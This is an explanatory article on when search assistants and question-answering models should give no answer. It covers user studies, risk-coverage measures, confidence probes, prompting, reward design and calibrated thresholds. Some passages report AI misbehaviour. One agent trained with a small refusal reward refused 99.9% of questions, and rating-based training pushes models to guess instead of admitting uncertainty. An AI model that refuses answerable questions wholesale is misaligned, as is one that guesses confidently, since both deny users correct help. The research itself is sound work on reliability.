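Failures to answer led to some harmful actions, though fewer than incorrect information did. One participant told Siri about a man who had clutched his chest and fallen. Siri misheard and returned irrelevant web results. The participant then asked only what to do if a man falls down, read the pages that came up, and decided to keep him still and check for bleeding. Those steps might suit someone who had tripped, but this man may have been having a heart attack.

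At least one case in the bottom row also involved a null answer. A participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. After asking Alexa to define each word, the participant tried "FDA Ginseng", and Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. The participant concluded, "I think it's safe to take." The judges thought this mistake could be fatal. The participant may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

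Siri's results also show that links don't always make a null answer safe. Siri often displayed a list of web pages instead of a direct answer. Bickmore and colleagues attribute both Siri's high completion rate and its high rate of potential harm to these lists. The lists gave participants something to read, and some drew dangerous conclusions from it.

### The cost differs between users

Some people get far more null answers than others. Bickmore and colleagues accepted only native English speakers because, in a pilot, the assistants misrecognised non-native speakers so often that the sessions produced very little data. A null answer that delays the average user by a few seconds can be a serious problem for someone who gets one nearly every time.

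Google shows fewer Overviews to people who type keywords than to people who write full questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may therefore see more AI-written answers than experienced ones. They would benefit more from correct answers but also see more mistakes. The number of Overviews also varies by topic, with fewer for politics, for example.

Null answers can also drive people to other sources. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes reactions to an AI assistant for policy and development research that sometimes replied "I don't know". One user found this very useful and called it "half of the answer". Another warned that if it happened repeatedly, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Searching the web might produce an answer, but it may be less reliable than one from the assistant's curated collection.

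The effects of a null answer can extend to later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised them every time, and others had one that sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random and the advice was equally good in both groups, so any difference between them came from experiencing abstention.

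People who considered themselves financially knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of recommendations these people had to weigh against their own judgment. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained. Scoring each query separately can't capture either effect.

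A null answer can also help users by leaving their doubts intact. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong advice rarely left doubts intact.

### Is a correct null good enough?

A null answer to an unanswerable query doesn't deprive the user of a direct answer, but the user may still need to know what is wrong with the question. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" She didn't, but in January 2021 Bing answered "1896". Any of the replies below would have been better, though some are more helpful than others.

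| Form of null | Possible reply | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Links only | Nothing about the question |
| Plain statement | "I don't know." | The system has no answer |
| Reason | "I couldn't find a reliable source for a date." | The search failed |
| Corrected premise | "Marie Curie didn't discover uranium." | The question contains a mistake |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean polonium or radium?" | The question may contain a mistake |

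A null answer annoys users least because they seldom notice it. In this case, however, it leaves the user believing that Curie discovered uranium, and the links may not correct the mistake.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

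Refusals without a reason scored only about 1.2. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, explaining that the system had found either too little information or conflicting information raised the score to 1.9. When four were refusals, giving a reason raised the score only to 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

These ratings don't show that a false answer is better for the user than a refusal. Participants risked nothing by believing the false answers, and they weren't told which ones were false when they rated them. The refusals also didn't significantly change their overall rating of the system. But Nahar and colleagues warn that if developers train models on ratings of individual replies, the models may learn to guess instead of abstaining.

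Participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused to answer higher overall than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. People like them may therefore most need protection from wrong answers.

Refusals didn't make participants think that the system's other answers were more accurate. In the finance experiment, confident users became more willing to accept advice, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Users in the finance experiment were told that the AI advised selectively, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants had to infer this from the refusals. The finance experiment also measured whether people followed the advice, not how accurate they thought it was.

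Kim and colleagues tested replies that address the premise, using 100 questions with a doubtful premise, such as where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. Five raters compared "This question is unanswerable" with a longer reply, which added that the system couldn't verify that anyone sells the animal. The raters preferred the longer reply. They also preferred it to one padded with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, so they weren't just rewarding length. The replies were close to ideal, however, and the study didn't measure whether people ended up better informed.

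Replies that correct a false premise could be useful for many queries. Kim and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions that began with words like "who" or "where", and in 30 of them the linked Wikipedia page didn't support the premise. Asai and Choi had found false premises in only 3% of their sample. The two figures measure different things, since a premise can be true without appearing on a particular page. For the same reason, a system might "correct" a user who was right.

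A more detailed null answer can contain more errors, as with the Overview that denied Yo-Yo Ma's induction into a hall of fame. Users may not notice a bad explanation. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, showed 160 people answers with notes about their sources, confidence and limitations. Participants could tell when the stated confidence didn't match their own, but they couldn't detect irrelevant notes about limitations. Whether the notes were in words or graphics made no clear difference.

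In DiscoBench, asking a clarifying question worked far better than guessing, but the users were simulated. Real users may lose patience or not know how to answer. Nahar and colleagues left clarification requests for later research.

### When is a cost of zero close enough?

Treating a missed answer as harmless changes the choice between Systems A and B only if bad answers are almost harmless too. System B gives 130 fewer bad answers than System A but misses 160 more answers, so B is better for users if missed answers are harmless. Suppose instead that each missed answer delays the user by 17 seconds, as in the eye-tracking study, and that a correct null does no harm. B is then still better if a bad answer does more harm than a delay of about 21 seconds.

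A System C that never answers would give 50 fewer bad answers than B and have 380 more missed answers. If users lose no time from missed answers, C is the best of the three. If each missed answer loses them 17 seconds, C is better than B only when a bad answer loses them more than about two minutes. Treating missed answers as harmless can therefore work well for comparing two reasonably useful systems, but it can't show when a system has become too cautious.

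Someone who gets a null answer from a speaker may have to find a phone and search again. If that takes two minutes, B is better than A only when a bad answer loses the user more than about two and a half minutes, and C is better than B only when it loses them more than 15 minutes. In an emergency, a null answer could do as much harm as a wrong one, so treating it as harmless would be badly wrong.

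Treating the harm of a null answer as zero is a fair approximation when the user can easily read reliable links just below the missing answer, a short delay doesn't matter and a wrong answer would do much more harm. A desktop search about whether two medicines are safe together often meets these conditions, as long as the user isn't in immediate danger. The approximation gets worse as search engines push the links further down the page, and it doesn't hold for people who rarely get an answer. For unanswerable queries, a null answer does little harm if the user can soon see that there is nothing to find, but a user with a mistaken premise needs a correction.

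## How can a system withhold the answers most likely to be wrong?

A null answer protects the user only if it replaces an answer that would have been bad. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, Copilot declined about half of the queries, but the answers it gave were less reliable than those of ChatGPT, which declined none. To do better, a system needs a way to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

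### Ten answers and a threshold

In selective answering, the system gives each draft answer a confidence score and shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of draft answers it shows, and selective risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong. A system that always abstains has a coverage of zero, and its selective risk is undefined because it shows no answers.

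Suppose a system has drafted ten answers, six right and four bad (AD− or UD). The right-hand columns show what happens when the threshold equals the score in each row.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | bad | 30% | 33% |
| 0.85 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.71 | bad | 60% | 33% |
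| 0.64 | right | 70% | 29% |
| 0.52 | bad | 80% | 38% |
| 0.40 | right | 90% | 33% |
| 0.31 | bad | 100% | 40% |

If the developer wants at most a quarter of the answers shown to be bad, the lowest threshold that works is 0.80. It lets through four right answers and one bad one, and withholds three bad answers and two right ones. A stricter threshold can increase the risk. At 0.90 the risk rises from 20% to 33%, because the third most confident answer is bad.

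Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it is the average of the risk column, here about 25%. Perfect confidence scores would rank all six right answers above the four bad ones, for an area of 11%. The area can't be zero because full coverage includes the bad answers. Random scores would give about 40%, so this system's scores are roughly halfway between random and perfect.

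The area is useful for comparing confidence scores, but it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. To compare particular thresholds, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*),

where *t* is the confidence that the user requires. This is the earlier break-even rule in another form. If *t* is 50%, showing the top five answers has a utility of 0.15 and showing all ten has 0.10. If *t* is 75%, showing only the top two (0.05) is better than showing five (0.025).

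### The 2019 method

Reading models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Su and colleagues wanted a more reliable confidence score than these probabilities, so they left the reading model unchanged and trained a second model to score its answers.

Since only AD− and UD count as losses in their formula for risk, the second model has to rank correct answers (AD+) above both. To train it, the researchers ran the finished reading model on data it hadn't been trained on and sorted the outputs into the five outcomes. They then paired correct answers with bad ones. If the correct answer has confidence *g* and the bad one *b*, the loss for the pair is

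max(0, 1 − *g* + *b*).

For example, if the correct answer scores 0.8 and the bad one scores 0.6, the loss is 0.8, even though the order is right. The loss reaches zero only when the correct answer scores 1 and the bad one scores 0. The training leaves out null outputs because they contain no answer to withhold.

The second model's input comes from inside the reading model. BERT processes a passage in layers, each of which revises the list of numbers that represents each word. Normally, only the last layer's numbers determine where the answer starts and ends. Su and colleagues attached a probe, which is a simple linear scorer, to every layer. Each probe predicts the answer's location from that layer's numbers alone. The probes don't affect the reading model's output.

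When the researchers plotted the probes' results for three examples, the same position in the passage stood out from the bottom layer to the top for the correct answer. For the AD− and the UD, several positions stood out, and the pattern changed between layers. A small neural network turns these patterns into a confidence score between 0 and 1. It sorts the strongest signals by size, because the researchers expected uncertainty to depend more on how the signals are distributed than on which words they fall on.

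Finally, the developer chooses an acceptable level of risk and looks for a threshold that achieves it on labelled data.

The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve with BERT as the reading model. Lower is better.

| Confidence score | SogouRC | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The reading model's own probability | 15.28 | 27.02 |
| Average over three stages of training | 14.95 | 26.40 |
| Average over three separately trained models | 14.58 | 23.99 |
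| Probes on every layer | 14.16 | 23.41 |
| Perfect score | 5.23 | 7.92 |

The probes did best on both datasets, and they take less computation than running three separate models. But they closed only 11% of the gap between the raw probability's score and a perfect score on the real search queries in SogouRC, and 19% on SQuAD 2.0.

Another measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. On SogouRC, this was 74% for the raw probability and 75% for the probes; guessing would give 50%. Much of the improvement didn't require the intermediate layers. A probe on the last layer alone gave an area under the risk–coverage curve of 14.60, about the same as the three separate models.

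UD was the hardest outcome to separate from correct answers. When Su and colleagues plotted score distributions for BiDAF, an older reading model, answers to unanswerable queries clustered at the high end of the three simpler scores, as correct answers did. The probes helped, but UD was still the hardest to separate, probably because it has no stable pattern for them to detect. The BERT results fit this explanation. On the answerable part of SogouRC, where UD can't occur, the chance of ranking a correct answer above a bad one was 88% instead of 75%.

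### Do null outputs count?

It is not entirely clear whether the risk figures in the 2019 paper are a share of all outputs above the threshold or only of the non-null ones. The formulas for coverage and selective risk add up all outputs above the threshold. Taken literally, this includes nulls, which have a loss of zero and would therefore count as safe answers. However, the training and the plotted scores use only AD+, AD− and UD, so the results may leave out nulls too.

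System A shows 660 answers, of which 180 are bad, so its selective risk without a threshold is 27%. Counting its 340 null answers as covered would lower the risk to 18% (180 out of 1,000), although users would see exactly the same answers.

The area for a perfect score depends only on the share of outputs that are bad, and an area of 5.23 corresponds to a share of about 30%. If the total counts only answers, about 30% of the answers BERT gave without a threshold were bad, but if the total also includes nulls, the share of bad answers was higher.

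### Checking for an answer first

A system can also check whether the retrieved pages contain an answer before it writes one. This targets UD directly. Lajewska and Balog (2024) built such a check for conversational search in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*. A BERT-based classifier estimates the probability that each sentence in the top three passages contains part of the answer. The system takes the highest probability in each passage, averages the three, and treats the question as answerable if the average exceeds 0.25.

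This check was right for 89.1% of the test cases, compared with 83.9% for the best of the ChatGPT-3.5 set-ups that judged single passages. But a program that always replied "answerable" would have scored 88.9%, because 4,035 of the 4,539 cases were answerable. The cases also came from only 38 questions, combined with different sets of passages.

Adding training examples from SQuAD 2.0 raised the classifier's accuracy on single sentences from 75.2% to 77.9% but lowered its accuracy on sets of passages to 84.8%. Lajewska and Balog suggest that SQuAD 2.0 teaches the classifier to look for short answers within one sentence, whereas answers in conversational search often span several.

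Newer models seem better at this kind of check, judging by how well Gemini 1.5 Pro performed in tests by Joren and colleagues. But blocking every answer that fails the check would also remove some correct ones.

### Prompts

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. Xie and colleagues tried three versions of this on six models with Wikipedia search. In one, they told the model that abstention was a valid response to an unanswerable query. In another, they included examples of good abstentions. In the self-evaluation version, the model assessed whether the query was answerable before responding.

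| Method | Correct on answerable queries | Abstained on unanswerable queries | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Permission to abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-evaluation | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

All three raised mean abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered answer accuracy by less than two points. They also reduced the cost per correct response, even though self-evaluation adds a step.

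Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 queries are unanswerable. Adding the examples would remove about 26 answers to unanswerable queries and 14 correct answers. That is worthwhile if a UD does at least about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. The calculation leaves out any change in wrong answers to answerable queries, because the paper doesn't separate these from nulls.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Permission to abstain raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's abstention rate from 52.5% to 68.8%, and its answer accuracy also rose slightly. The same prompt raised o4-mini's abstention rate by only 3.3 points. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's abstention rate by 17 points but lowered its answer accuracy by 5.5 points. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on the model it will be used with.

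Even with the best prompt, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable queries. Some of the gain may also be superficial. The judge counted replies with important caveats as abstentions, and a prompt about abstention could lead a model to add caveats to an answer it would have given anyway.

### Training that makes abstention worse

Prompts that tell a model to withhold doubtful answers work against habits it acquired in training. Developers usually train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a question many times and gets a reward for a correct final answer. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both get no reward, as in tests that score only accuracy.

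*EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted from the searchable collection. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3–14%, depending on the run, after at most 100 steps of training with Search-R1, a widely used method.

Giving a system a small reward for abstaining can lead it to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained an agent from scratch with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for a refusal, and the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. At the start of training, the agent seldom finds an answer, whereas refusing takes no effort and always earns a reward.

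The paper's alternative is a different refusal reward for each question. The researchers first measure how often an ordinary trained agent gets the question right. If that share is *p*, the basic reward for refusing is

1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, refusing pays better than answering whenever *p* is below 50%. With γ at 0.2, the setting that worked best, it pays better only when *p* is below about 25%. The reward also falls if the agent refuses too often across a batch of questions, and rises if it refuses too seldom.

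The researchers applied this to an agent that had already learned to search from 5,000 worked examples. Without a refusal reward, it answered 55.2% of questions correctly and refused 1.2%. With the adjusted reward, it answered 52.9% correctly and refused 19.2%, which is about 160 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones per 1,000 questions. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 also cut wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy to 48.8%. All the test questions came from datasets of answerable questions, so the results concern AD− and AN and don't show whether the agent would give fewer answers to unanswerable queries.

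### Training reasoning models to stop

Two papers from autumn 2026, neither involving web search, address a different failure, in which a reasoning model detects that information is missing but answers anyway.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning. The rest was often repeated attempts to solve the problem regardless. The researchers therefore rewarded models for stopping soon after noticing the gap:

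reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5*e*.

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, and *e* is the share of the reasoning that comes after the model first mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, three quarters of its reasoning is redundant and the reward is 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, the reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but the researchers checked for this and didn't find it.

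After the training, four models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, with an average rise of 17.5 percentage points according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning was 44% shorter. A plain penalty for long reasoning shortened it further but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The prompt already warned that information might be missing, so the training helped beyond what the prompt achieved. All four models were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

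Li and Gu train a model on a single problem about a phone call, with the rate left out. They use two copies of the model. One copy gets an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The other gets no instruction and learns to imitate the first, word by word, so nobody has to label the problem or supply an answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct on answerable problems | Abstained on unanswerable problems |
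|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 47.8% |
| With the instruction | 90.0% | 78.7% |
| After training, no instruction | 89.1% | 85.9% |

Two sentences of instruction were enough to get most of the improvement. Training added another 7 points, but for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction alone worked better than training. Leaving the rate out of the training problem was essential. When Li and Gu put it back for Qwen3-4B, the model's abstention rate stayed at about its original level. This suggests that the model could already recognise an incomplete problem, and that training mainly affected whether it acted on that recognition.

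### Thresholds with a guarantee

Prompts and training change how often a model abstains, but they don't guarantee any particular error rate. Developers who want that guarantee return to scores and thresholds.

A high score can mean little on its own, so some systems compare it with the scores of earlier examples. This technique is called conformal prediction. *Less is More* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used it when applying the 2019 division of risk to questions about products on Amazon, with customer reviews as the possible answers. One customer asked whether a Dell laptop came with a warranty. No review mentioned warranties, but the system gave the top review a 74% probability of being relevant. Conformal prediction converted this to a confidence of only 0.48, so the system rejected the review and returned nothing. The conversion makes a threshold easier to choose, but for any one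 set of earlier examples it keeps the reviews in the same order. A threshold that removes a bad review will therefore also remove any good review ranked below it.

Language models that write their own answers need other kinds of score. Some systems use the average probability of the words in the answer. Others use semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. Entropy is low if a model names Joseph Lawrence as the maker of Listerine in nine answers out of ten, and high if it gives five different names. Entropy is also low when a model makes the same mistake every time, which one misleading search result could cause.

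*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows how to set a threshold on any such score with a statistical guarantee. The developer runs the model on a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many answers get through and how many of those are wrong, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The developer then chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this upper limit within the target error rate.

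Suppose a threshold lets 200 answers through and 12 are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 10%. Hoeffding's bound, a simple formula, adds √(ln 20 / 400) to the observed rate and gives an upper limit of nearly 15%, so the threshold fails. The more exact Clopper–Pearson method gives a limit just under 10%, so the threshold passes. Both calculations assume that the threshold was fixed in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds is more likely to find one that passes by luck, so each must meet a stricter limit for the 95% confidence to hold.

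Dong and Shinnou tested the method on TriviaQA, randomly splitting the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. These are the results for a 5% target with the Clopper–Pearson method.

| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Splits with no valid threshold | Share answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39% | 3.7% |
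| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 5.7% |

The last two columns cover only splits with a valid threshold, and Vicuna-7B had only one. When no threshold is valid, the method reports that the target is unattainable. This is more useful than a threshold that only appears to work, but the developer still needs a better model, a better score or a looser target.

The published experiments don't follow the proof exactly. The proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for how many there are. The algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set, without the correction, and keeps the last one that passes. The measured error rates were mostly within the targets on these datasets, but that doesn't guarantee the same result on other data.

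Such gaps between proof and practice can make a method miss its target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this happens to an earlier method. That method picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target on the calibration data, with a small margin. But risk can fall as well as rise when a threshold loosens, as it did among the ten answers above, so the method can pick a threshold that met the target by luck. With 25 calibration examples and a target of 20%, the true error rate was 20.8%. The excess is tiny, but it proves that the method's guarantee doesn't hold in general.

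Wang and colleagues start from a strict threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then loosen it only as far as their proof allows. This caution can leave many questions unanswered. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions answered with a target error rate of 20%.

| Model | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 5.8% |
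| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 0.4% |

For every model, close to 20% of the answers shown with the earlier method were wrong. With the new method, the figure was 9–12%, far below the target, which means that many of the extra nulls turned out to be unnecessary. The new method was much less restrictive on two multiple-choice datasets, where it showed 61% to nearly 100% of answers.

The two guarantees also differ in what they cover. Dong and Shinnou guarantee that the chosen threshold will probably meet the target. Wang and colleagues guarantee only the average over many possible calibration sets, so one threshold can miss the target if others do better than required. A company that calibrates its product once may care more about the first guarantee.

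Both depend on how the researchers define an error. Dong and Shinnou found that Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on only 12.5% of TriviaQA questions when it answered all of them. Wang and colleagues found that about 20% of the same model's answers were wrong even when it answered only the third of questions it was most confident about. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose wording was similar enough to the recorded one, and differences in grading and prompts probably explain most of the gap. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the true error rate can be higher than a guaranteed 5%.

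### When the queries change

These guarantees also assume that future queries are exchangeable with the calibration queries, meaning that the two could swap places without changing any of the probabilities. Wang and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption for their main results that every query is drawn independently from the same source. The model and its settings must also stay the same.

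These assumptions can easily fail in web search. Suppose a developer tunes System B on queries of which 20% are unanswerable. System B answers 60% of answerable queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, and it answers 7.5% of unanswerable ones. About 8% of the answers it shows are therefore bad, which meets a target of 10%. If the share of unanswerable queries rises to 40%, about 12% of the answers shown are bad, and at 60% about 20% are. The system and its threshold are the same, but there are fewer correct answers to show and more chances to give a UD.

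The kind of unanswerable query matters as well. In the over-searching experiment, models abstained far more often on queries with a false premise than on underspecified ones. A calibration set full of false-premise questions, such as ones about tigers' eggs, would therefore make a system look much safer than it would be with underspecified queries like "cost to mail letter to usa". Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their unanswerable queries, taken from existing benchmarks, may not match what people type into a search engine.

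A developer can reduce the problem by regularly labelling a fresh sample of real queries and resetting the threshold. But even a well-calibrated threshold controls only the average error rate over all answers shown. A system could meet a 5% error target overall and still be wrong in half of its answers about medicines, if few people ask about them.

Separate thresholds for risky topics would help, but each needs its own labelled data. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of the answers shown about doses are wrong. By the Clopper–Pearson method, if the threshold is fixed in advance, at least 299 labelled answers about doses would have to pass it, all of them correct. If one of them were wrong, the developer would need more than 470.
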